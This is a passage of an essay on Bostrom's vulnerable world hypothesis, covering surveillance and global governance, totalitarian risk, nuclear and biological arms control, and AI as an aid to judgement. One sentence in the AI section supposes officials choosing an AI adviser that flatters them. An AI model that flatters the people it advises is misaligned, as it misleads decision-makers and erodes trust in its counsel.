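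A more serious practical problem seems to be that the people most likely to destroy a city are among the least likely to volunteer. The treatment would therefore have to be compulsory and nearly universal, and the governments imposing it would have the unimproved motives that worried Russell in 1924. Bostrom expects little from reducing the number of such people. He sees more promise in the first few years after a discovery, when perhaps only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use it. Careful screening of applicants could then keep out some dangerous people, without changing anyone's character, while other people work on a lasting defence.

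### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord recommends that humanity first make itself safe and then spend a long time working out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible. He calls this second stage the *long reflection*. It would give moral understanding time to catch up with power, and it fits Bostrom's aim of keeping options open.

The long reflection begins only after the worst danger has passed, so it can't help people get through that danger. Hanson has also objected that preventing irreversible changes everywhere would take something close to a world government, which might never allow the reflection to end. A narrower version avoids much of this problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without widespread approval. States would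 postpone one hard-to-reverse decision while ordinary life continued.

### AI as an aid to judgement

According to the same paper, AI is likely to help people reason by checking claims, forecasting events and predicting the effects of policies. The paper cites an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. AI negotiators might also help rival states reach agreements that depend on secret information, because the AIs could examine the secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest.

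Forecasting is one way for AI to earn trust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI systems could outperform the best human forecasters and build a track record on questions whose answers people can later check. People might then trust the same systems on more controversial questions that are harder to check. That trust would have less support, because a system can predict events well and still give poor advice about what to aim for. The forecasts also improve decisions only if officials consult and act on them.

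Governments may not use AI in ways that improve their judgement. Politicians already choose many advisers for loyalty or personal acquaintance, and they could choose an AI system that flatters them. Security rules can keep civil servants in sensitive posts from using the best models. AI can also argue persuasively for falsehoods, and people who know this may stop listening to good arguments too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends changing procurement rules, training officials early and setting standards for how AI advisers behave.

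AI that improves judgement can also speed up research, which makes the central difficulty especially severe here. One answer is to apply differential development within AI. Companies have some choice about which products to build first, so funders could pay for forecasting and fact-checking tools early, and researchers could collect the data those tools need. During very rapid progress, having these tools even a few months sooner could matter a great deal.

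Some work can reasonably wait for better AI. Searching by hand for new drugs makes less sense if machines will soon do it much faster. Other decisions have to be made before superintelligence exists. A group could use less advanced AI to seize a government or a company, and would then control whatever more powerful systems came later. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these may last, as the main treaty on outer space has for nearly 60 years. New institutions also take years to negotiate, and AI can't shorten the fixed terms of elected officials.

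A reader of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that the paper assumes people can control a superintelligence, which nobody has shown. If they can't, any plan to leave the hard questions to it fails, and the argument for settling important matters beforehand becomes stronger.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Before either country has built superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. They could therefore agree in advance that the winner will share, but once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to agree.

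## Closing the gap by surveillance and global governance

A promise to share the future is unreliable unless somebody can make the winner keep it. Bostrom treats the lack of such an enforcer as one of two *governance gaps* that leave civilisation exposed to a black ball. The other is that even a well-run state can't stop every dangerous individual or small group within its borders.

He identifies these gaps partly by ruling out other safeguards. In his story of the easy bomb, secrecy and restrictions on ingredients fail. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die, and caution in one laboratory does little if others rush ahead. That leaves *preventive policing*, which means detecting and stopping people before they act, and *global governance*, which means getting states to reach agreements and keep them.

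### Which remedy fits which danger

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon of mass destruction that anyone can make | The main remedy | Needed if some states won't police their own people |
| A weapon that rewards whoever strikes first | Little help, and possibly harmful | The main remedy |
| Small harms by billions of people that add up to disaster | Usually unnecessary | Needed to stop states free-riding |
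| A hidden risk of accident | Little help | Little help |

Stronger policing at home could make war between states worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks the overall effect could just as plausibly be bad.

Pollution needs less intrusive policing because emissions take time to build up to dangerous levels. A government can fine polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few escape punishment. But governments still have to agree on the rules, and each would like the others to bear the cost.

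Neither surveillance nor global governance does much to prevent accidents from hidden dangers, because both improve coordination, while preventing such accidents requires insight into the danger. Bostrom therefore says only that the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities.

Preventing some dangers requires both surveillance and global governance. Suppose anyone with basic training could make a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release. Every state would then have to watch its population closely enough to stop every attempt, and a single state that refused would endanger the rest. It might refuse for an admirable reason, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a state, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other states would need some way to make it comply.

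A singleton could be a world government, but it could also be a dominant superpower. Bostrom says it would be enough for the hypothesis if one country could impose a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency. In his 2013 article, he noted that political units have grown over history, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city states, nations and international alliances, and that this trend might eventually produce a singleton. Recent history gives this extrapolation mixed support. International organisations have multiplied since 1945, but the break-up of empires has raised the number of United Nations members from 51 to 193.

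### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might involve. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In this scenario, everyone on Earth wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the recording. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

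Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until investigators need them. Both people and machines monitor the officers. In one variation, the system sends an anonymized version of a suspicious recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and passes it to the authorities only if at least ten think it deserves a closer look. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of all the ways people could use such a system.

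How reliable a surveillance system must be depends on how much damage one missed attempt could do. Suppose the 8,000 undeterrable people from Bostrom's one-in-a-million estimate each make one attempt. A system that stops 99.9 per cent of these attempts lets eight through. If each destroys a city, the result is terrible, but civilisation survives. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, the system must miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000 to keep the chance of even one success below 10 per cent.

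States could also lock people up in advance. Bostrom imagines imprisoning anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. He is predicting what frightened people would accept, and he mentions milder options, such as keeping suspects away from the necessary equipment or making only people of particular concern wear tags.

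### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, the system could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. This is true if GDP is measured at *purchasing-power parity*, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, but not at market exchange rates. Monitoring the 2019 world population of about 7.7 billion would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 0.8 per cent of world output at purchasing-power parity (roughly $135 trillion) and 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates (roughly $87 trillion).

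The claim was therefore true only at purchasing power when he published it. By 2026 it was also true at market rates, though only just. Monitoring about 8.3 billion people would cost $1.16 trillion, and world output was around $120 trillion. Market rates are more suitable for pricing cameras and computer chips, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing power is more suitable for the wages of local monitoring staff.

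Countries also differ widely from the average. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, $140 per person is 14 per cent of national output, but in one that produces $70,000 it is 0.2 per cent. Rich countries would probably have to pay for much of the system, and would presumably want to control what they paid for.

Bostrom gives $140 as a price at which the system would be affordable, not as an estimate of what it would cost. He expects falling hardware prices and better AI to make that price possible, and adds that the savings on crime, courts and prisons might exceed the cost. He is probably right that money would not be the main obstacle.

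### Building it before the alarm

Bostrom doubts that the world would act in time if it waited until a black ball appeared. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, and disarmament would have saved much of the more than $10 trillion the world spent on nuclear weapons. Yet after decades of effort, they had achieved only limited reductions. International agreements take years to negotiate, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

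Governments might also have only days or even hours to respond to a dangerous discovery. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. A reliable system of worldwide surveillance would take many years to build, so it would have to exist before the discovery.

Bostrom therefore considers building the system but leaving it mostly switched off. This standby arrangement would spare people the worst intrusions unless a threat appeared. But it would also leave a future government with a ready-made instrument of control, and Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, until someone who ignored it came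 to power.

Good design might reduce the danger. Using the system could require the consent of several independent bodies, and cryptography could limit what each official saw. If five bodies each had a 10 per cent chance of falling into bad hands, and those chances were independent, the chance of all five doing so would be 1 in 100,000. In practice the risk would be higher, because a party or an army that seizes one part of a state usually seizes the others too.

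Another weakness of a standby system is that nobody would know how well it worked. Engineers find the faults in a complicated system by using it, so one that had never run at full strength would probably miss more than one attempt in 76,000 on its first day.

Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in a calm period might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. This is a serious point, since governments often take sweeping powers after an attack and keep them. But people who want such powers for themselves can make the same argument, and outsiders will find it hard to tell them from people who sincerely want to prevent something worse.

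### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom concludes that protection against black balls is "a considerable reason in favor" of comprehensive surveillance and global governance. The weight given to this reason should be roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts in favour of something but can be outweighed. Bostrom doesn't judge the overall balance. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages because he thinks people already know them well, and he warns readers not to infer that they are weak. For anyone who wants to begin, he suggests partial measures where black balls seem most likely, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better systems for whistleblowers.

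Many critics overlook this and write as if he had recommended the Panopticon. Some of the confusion arises because he writes in the paper's opening summary that a general capacity to deal with easy weapons of mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", but leaves most of the qualifications until many pages later.

The qualification is a reply to the charge that Bostrom wants everyone to wear a tag, but not to the objection that a world surveillance state would make catastrophe more likely. If that objection is right, the measures fail even as protection, so they have no benefit to weigh against the loss of liberty and privacy. Bostrom concedes in a note that either remedy could in theory increase civilisation's total vulnerability.

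The qualification also leaves a mismatch between the harm he wants surveillance to prevent and the harm it might cause. His definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover, whereas a worldwide tyranny might be permanent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the hypothesis is true, and that surveillance would halve the resulting danger. It would then lower the chance of devastation by about 10 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of permanent tyranny by 2 points, it would be worth building only if permanent tyranny were less than five times as bad as devastation. Many people would say it is much worse than that, since the disaster could leave 85 per cent of humanity alive to rebuild.

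### Tyranny without an exit

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the best-known warning about this danger, in a chapter for a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He adds that people who turn to world government to deal with catastrophic risks could easily prepare the way for something worse.

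Totalitarian governments have done enormous harm even though most were short-lived. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that their worst crimes in the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people, perhaps more than 100 million. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became much freer after Mao.

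New leaders of totalitarian states could see that freer countries were doing better, and so could their subjects. A world government would have no such neighbours to envy or fear. Technology might also reduce internal threats to its rule, since constant surveillance would make revolts harder to organise and longer lives for rulers would make successions rarer. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* treats such a regime as a danger that deserves more research.

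Caplan's chapter also estimates the chance of lasting world totalitarianism over the next thousand years. He puts it at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, but even if both figures are ten times too high, a single world state would still be very dangerous.

Even a mild world government would leave people with no other government to move to. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that people would lose the power to "vote with their feet", and that voters who already know little about national policy would know even less about global policy. These objections are stronger against a government that runs everything than against a body with one narrow task. Bostrom asks only for the ability to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. Inspectors who can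 enter any weapons factory need no say over schools or taxes, though a body strong enough to disarm a great power might be hard to keep to its task.

Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, argued in reply to these fears that anarchy among states has risks too. Rival states have already fought two world wars and built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Caplan's estimates don't include the chance that these states destroy one another before a world government can form.

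### One government or many

Robin Hanson accepts that better governance could bring large benefits, but wants people to look as hard for new dangers in it as Bostrom looked for new advantages. He has argued that a world government could ruin everyone with one bad decision, much as a passing suicidal mood can kill a person who is usually well. In his reply to Bostrom, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he adds that existing governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing their response to alarming predictions about nanotechnology.

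Whether it is safer to have one government or many depends on how far a mistake spreads. Suppose there are 100 states, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of making a ruinous mistake this century. If a mistake ruins only the state that makes it, the chance that all 100 are ruined is practically zero. If one mistake anywhere ruins every state, the chance that all are ruined is 63 per cent. A single world government with the same 1 per cent chance of error would be more dangerous in the first case and much safer in the second.

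A bad economic policy or a cruel ideology usually does most of its damage within one country, and other countries can learn from it. Hanson's worry fits cases like these. Bostrom's fits cases like an engineered plague, which crosses borders. This is a good reason to share control over a few technologies whose harms would spread between countries and to leave most other matters to separate states.

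Some critics dispute the calculation's assumption that a world government would be no more reckless than an ordinary one. States have committed many of history's worst massacres and caused some of its worst famines, and the victims were often their own people. A world government determined to keep power would have reason to suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents, even harmless ones, and this could end in permanent stagnation. It would also have reason to develop terrible weapons, and so might draw a black ball itself.

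Bostrom describes how new technology could make such a government more dangerous. Leaders who kill much of their population today risk revolt and economic collapse. If AI-controlled police could put down any revolt, and robots could replace human workers, neither danger would restrain them. He suspects they would also have less to gain from killing, since they would already be secure and rich. That is plausible for a ruler who wants only power and comfort, but some of the worst tyrants also killed for ideological reasons.

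Another objection is that a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Bostrom writes that effective global governance makes the problem of a first-strike weapon trivial to solve, because the authorities can forbid states to use it. But governments already have full authority within their own borders, and many still subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming because the people who benefit are well organised. A world government could have the same weakness on a larger scale. Bostrom can answer that he specified *effective* governance, which makes his statement true but leaves open how anyone would create such a government.

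Critics also say that antidotes such as vaccines could protect against dangerous inventions without a police state. This doesn't contradict Bostrom, since an invention that such defences reliably stopped wouldn't be a black ball. But it may mean that very few real inventions are black balls, which would make his hypothesis less probable and so weaken his case for surveillance.

Some defenders suggest a compromise in which states accept intense surveillance of a few activities until the most dangerous period has passed. This would do much less damage than permanent surveillance of everything, but nobody has worked out how to make a powerful government give up its powers on the agreed date.

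### Who decides that humanity is not wise enough?

Any proposal to restrict people because they lack wisdom requires someone to judge that they lack it. In 2013 Bostrom warned that people could use "speculative risk-mongering" to excuse aggression, expensive and oppressive security bureaucracies, or limits on the civil liberties that "keep societies free and sane". Imperfect institutions that tried to guard against hypothetical dangers could instead increase existential risk. As one remedy, he considered keeping total public fear roughly constant, so that people who worry more about extinction worry less about smaller dangers, such as the occasional terrorist attack.

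Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, extend this worry to the researchers themselves. They use the term *response risk* for the danger that studying catastrophe might lead to recommendations that do more harm than good. They argue that the field relies too heavily on three uncommon beliefs: that humanity should explore becoming something more than human, that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, and that effects on the distant future often matter most. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broad family of theories that includes the second belief.

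These beliefs affect who counts as wise. Suppose humanity decided to stop developing major new technologies and lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years. Many people might call that its wisest decision. Under Bostrom's classification, that future is permanent stagnation, in the same broad category as extinction. Cremer and Kemp suggest studying how catastrophes happen separately from the question of which futures are good, and using surveys and public deliberation to learn what people want.

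Their criticism applies less to the vulnerable world hypothesis than to some of Bostrom's earlier work, because it doesn't take unusual moral views to want to prevent the deaths of more than a billion living people. Bostrom also argued in 2013 that a democratic approach would support reducing existential risk if most people would come to favour it after careful thought. Most people probably would favour the goal, but even those who badly want to avoid extinction may reject a means such as wearing a camera around their necks.

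Émile Torres wrote a history of the field with SJ Beard, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), and has since become one of its fiercest critics. Torres argues that people who believe an almost infinitely valuable future is at stake can justify nearly anything to protect it, including mass surveillance and violence. The danger is real, because a large enough benefit will outweigh any harm in a calculation. But the potential for misuse doesn't make the belief false, and a firm rule against certain means would limit the danger without denying the value of the future.

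In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay in Noema magazine, the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan argues that companies gain from warning about the machines they are building, because the warnings let them pose as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need enormous investment and little regulation. If extinction is at stake, public debate looks like a luxury. He thinks citizens can decide whether a technology should exist without understanding how it works, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

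O'Sullivan's account of the companies' motives doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since companies can profit from warnings that are true. He suggests that developers should have to demonstrate safety before releasing a system, that international agreements should limit the most dangerous research, and that citizens' assemblies should have real authority over controversial uses of AI. But he objects to letting a small group use the danger as a reason to decide for everyone else.

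The same point can support intervention. By O'Sullivan's own account, a small number of technologists and investors already decide what to build, and everyone else lives with the results. A government that leaves a technology alone therefore also lets a few people decide for the rest, usually without a vote. Democratic control would mean giving the public a say over both the technology and the measures against it.

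Public control is hardest to achieve when the danger has to stay secret. In 1979 the American magazine The Progressive published an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, although the Department of Energy had gone to court to stop it. Bostrom quotes its author, Howard Morland, who believed that letting a few official experts put subjects off limits protected the makers of these weapons from scrutiny. The article did little harm, because building such a bomb takes the resources of a state. If anyone could have built one at home, the article might have led to millions of deaths, and the officials would have been in Szilard's position, unable to explain their secrecy without revealing the information.

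## The argument applied to nuclear weapons and dangerous biology

Szilard faced a version of that dilemma in real life. In June 1945 he and six other scientists on the secret American bomb project, led by James Franck, sent the secretary of war a report on how the bomb would change international politics. It was one of several attempts to make governments prepare for a weapon they were about to have.

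### The bomb and the institutions of 1945

The *Franck Report* (1945) argued that science had often provided a defence against the weapons it made possible, but that scientists couldn't promise one against nuclear bombs. Protection could "come only from the political organization of the world". Secrecy would fail within a few years because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. Buying up uranium would fail because a country as large as the Soviet Union was almost certain to have some. A bigger stockpile wouldn't prevent a surprise attack. Without an international agreement, Americans would have to scatter their factories and cities so thinly that no 500 square miles were worth destroying.

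The scientists also wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before considering its use against Japan. They feared nobody would trust a country that built such a weapon in secret, used it without warning and then proposed to ban it. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says that neither the government's committee on the bomb nor its panel of scientific advisers seriously considered the report's recommendations on international control.

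Franck and his colleagues described a failure of coordination. They thought every great power would want an agreement and that only a lack of trust could prevent one. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, came much closer to Bostrom's argument. In his April *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), he warned President Truman that moral progress had fallen so far behind technical progress that the bomb might eventually destroy civilisation. He expected cheaper methods of production to put it within reach of smaller nations or even groups. His September *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) described a race between "man's growing technical power for destructiveness" and people's ability to control themselves, individually and in groups.

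Stimson wanted governments to negotiate over the bomb without waiting for people to become wiser. He expected the Soviet Union to become freer only slowly, and he thought talks couldn't wait that long. He suggested that the United States offer to stop making bombs and lock away those it had, if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. He admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. But whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty mattered less to him than whether it was a willing partner by then.

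### A plan to own the dangerous parts

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to work out how international control could operate. They produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious idea they had started with, a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors.

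Their main reason was that nuclear power and nuclear bombs need mostly the same materials and plants, so inspectors would have to detect a change of purpose. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists and perhaps students. Few able people would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and wouldn't know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

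The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would not have to work out what a national enrichment plant was for, because any such plant would be a violation. The Authority would also do research, to attract good scientists and keep its knowledge up to date. It would spread its plants among many countries so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

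This plan depended on bomb material being scarce, which it isn't in Bostrom's easy bomb scenario. Barnard and colleagues noted that control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, but as far as anyone knew, they needed uranium. The consultants didn't expect anyone to sustain the Sun's fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, yet six years later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion. Because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, controlling uranium would have covered it too. Restricting an ingredient that many weapons share can therefore work even when people fail to predict the weapons.

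### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. In his June 1946 speech, *The Baruch Plan*, he told the delegates that they faced "a problem more of ethics than of physics". He kept the idea of an international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

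According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the Americans gave up little in the early stages and could back out with little loss. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and would have to show both under the plan before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made an equally one-sided counterproposal. States would destroy all bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each would set its own penalties for violations, and the veto would remain. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

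Zaidi and Dafoe call this failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because the Soviet army was much stronger in Europe. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have been enough to prevent the failure. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, an equal balance of forces, or leaders who cared far more about the distant future. They also caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

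A lack of wisdom doesn't adequately explain all of this, because a term that covers every failed negotiation explains very little. The Soviet leaders had good reason to think that inspections would weaken them, and better judgement wouldn't have removed that reason. The one clear failure of insight was about how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The American government had received an accurate forecast, but many officials preferred a more comfortable one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need many years to catch up and compared its industry with America's as "oxcart-versus-automobile". The scientists around Franck had thought other countries might need only three or four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

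The episode is also somewhat encouraging. For about a year, the only country with the bomb had an official policy of eventually giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a sufficiently frightening technology can win broad support for proposals that would normally look naive. Some of that support was cynical, and it disappeared quickly.

### What treaties achieved later

Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Governments settled for narrower measures. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and check that countries weren't diverting material to weapons. Treaties restricted nuclear tests in 1963 and the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. American and Soviet leaders limited the number of some of their missiles in 1972, and later agreed on reductions. The world's stockpile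 fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. It reports an argument that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The earlier Baruch Plan had looked to the Soviet Union like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If that is right, the main agreements came after the world had entered the dangerous region of Bostrom's diagram, and partly because it had. This is good evidence that coordination can improve, but it suggests that states may not cooperate until they are already in danger. The improvement can also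 be temporary. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

### Governance or luck?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief that Bostrom co-wrote, attributes the escape from nuclear catastrophe to luck and cites Kennedy's estimate that the odds of a nuclear holocaust had been "somewhere between one out of three and even".

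Past nuclear crises offer plenty of support for this view. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. His good sense may have prevented a war, but he might not have been on duty that night. On the other hand, his superiors might have hesitated if he had passed the alarm on, and the danger may have been smaller than it looks. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely each crisis was to end in war. If there were ten crises since 1945, each with a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through them all was about 35 per cent. If each carried a 1 per cent chance, it was about 90 per cent.

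The absence of smaller nuclear attacks is better evidence of good governance than the absence of a war that killed everyone. No one would have survived such a war to study it, but historians would easily have survived an attack on one city or one army, and there were many opportunities for such attacks. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam against opponents who had no nuclear weapons of their own, and in Vietnam it accepted defeat without using its own. Leaders refrained partly because they feared a wider war, but also because they had come to regard nuclear weapons as different from other weapons. Chance alone is unlikely to explain seventy years of small wars without a nuclear attack. Governance and shared norms probably deserve much of the credit, while luck probably played a larger part in the superpowers' worst crises.

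### Asilomar

Biologists had more success with a pause, though on a much easier problem. In the early 1970s, they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

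In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with a graded system. Experiments with greater potential danger required stricter containment, and scientists would continue to put off the riskiest ones. Researchers could also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. According to ORF Middle East, the guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. The Institutes issued those rules in 1976, began to relax them within three years as experiments showed no special danger, and had exempted most routine work by the early 1980s.

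Berg and his colleagues were worried about the unknown consequences of genetic engineering. They didn't argue that humanity lacked the wisdom for it, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings largely off the agenda. Critics have complained about this ever since, with some justification, because it let scientists decide which questions the public should worry about. The narrow agenda also made the pause easier to end, though, because experiments could show whether altered bacteria were dangerous but not whether society was morally ready.

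The later relaxation doesn't prove the pause was a mistake. The pause lasted seven months, and drug companies were selling human insulin from altered bacteria by 1982, so patients probably lost little. If the bacteria had been dangerous, the pause could have been extremely valuable. Asilomar is the best example of a precaution that ended when the evidence changed, as the argument from option value requires.

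### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use mostly one form of each. *Mirror bacteria* would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody can make them yet. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts that in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for a halt to attempts to create mirror bacteria, and supported the call with a 299-page technical report. They feared that immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and crops. Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

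Their case rests on the danger of mirror bacteria and the small benefit of making them, not on a claim that humanity generally lacks wisdom. Sebastian Oehm, whose company develops mirror proteins, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that mirror molecules could make useful drugs, partly because they last longer in the body, and that they aren't very dangerous. Mirror bacteria, he says, "are not very useful, but very dangerous". A ban on the bacteria would therefore leave most of the medical benefits available. This is close to the case in which Gardiner thought caution most reasonable, because people would give up little that they want.

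Many organisations have responded, mostly with statements and meetings:

- ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work.
- Scientists discussed the risks in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and the US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the subject.
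- The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation.
- The World Health Organization published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) in February 2026. In March, the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that costs could fall.

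In July 2026, experts were still discussing firmer measures, such as a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention or legal limits on selling long pieces of mirror DNA.

The main dispute is about where research should stop. Some scientists want to build a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, because it would simplify drug production. Others think this would bring researchers too close to creating mirror bacteria. Oehm argues against setting the limit just before the final step, because even a small violation would then put the world at risk. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would begin with a moratorium on research that deliberately aims at mirror cells and leave the harder cases to later conferences.

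The biochemist David Perrin expects mirror bacteria to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. He points to animal studies in which short mirror molecules provoked strong immune responses, and says several common antibiotics should still work. Perrin may be right, but nobody can safely make the bacteria to find out. Funders are instead paying for studies of how individual mirror molecules interact with immune systems and antibiotics, which don't require making the bacteria. BBC Science Focus reports expert estimates that it will be 10 to 30 years before anyone could build a mirror cell, which leaves time for such studies.

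### From a policy brief to DNA screening

In September 2014 Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and four colleagues wrote a brief for the Future of Humanity Institute listing what governments could do about the risks of powerful technology. It covers synthetic biology, geoengineering, AI and small-scale manufacturing that could escape government control. Its explanation of why governments do too little is almost entirely about wisdom in this sense, though it doesn't mention a wisdom gap by name. The causes it lists are free-riding between countries, one-sided lobbying by industry, the lack of past disasters to learn from and future generations' inability to vote.

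The brief also estimates the danger in dollars. If the world produces $70 trillion a year and future output is discounted at 3 per cent, all future output is worth over $2,000 trillion today. Participants at a 2008 conference put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by technology at more than 10 per cent over a century, or about 0.1 per cent a year. If such a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of civilisation's value, the expected loss would be about $200 billion a year. The 10 per cent figure is the opinion of a small and unusually worried group. But even if the true risk were a hundred times lower, the expected loss would still be $2 billion a year. Ord later estimated that spending on existential risks was less than 0.001 per cent of world output, which is under $0.7 billion a year on the same figures.

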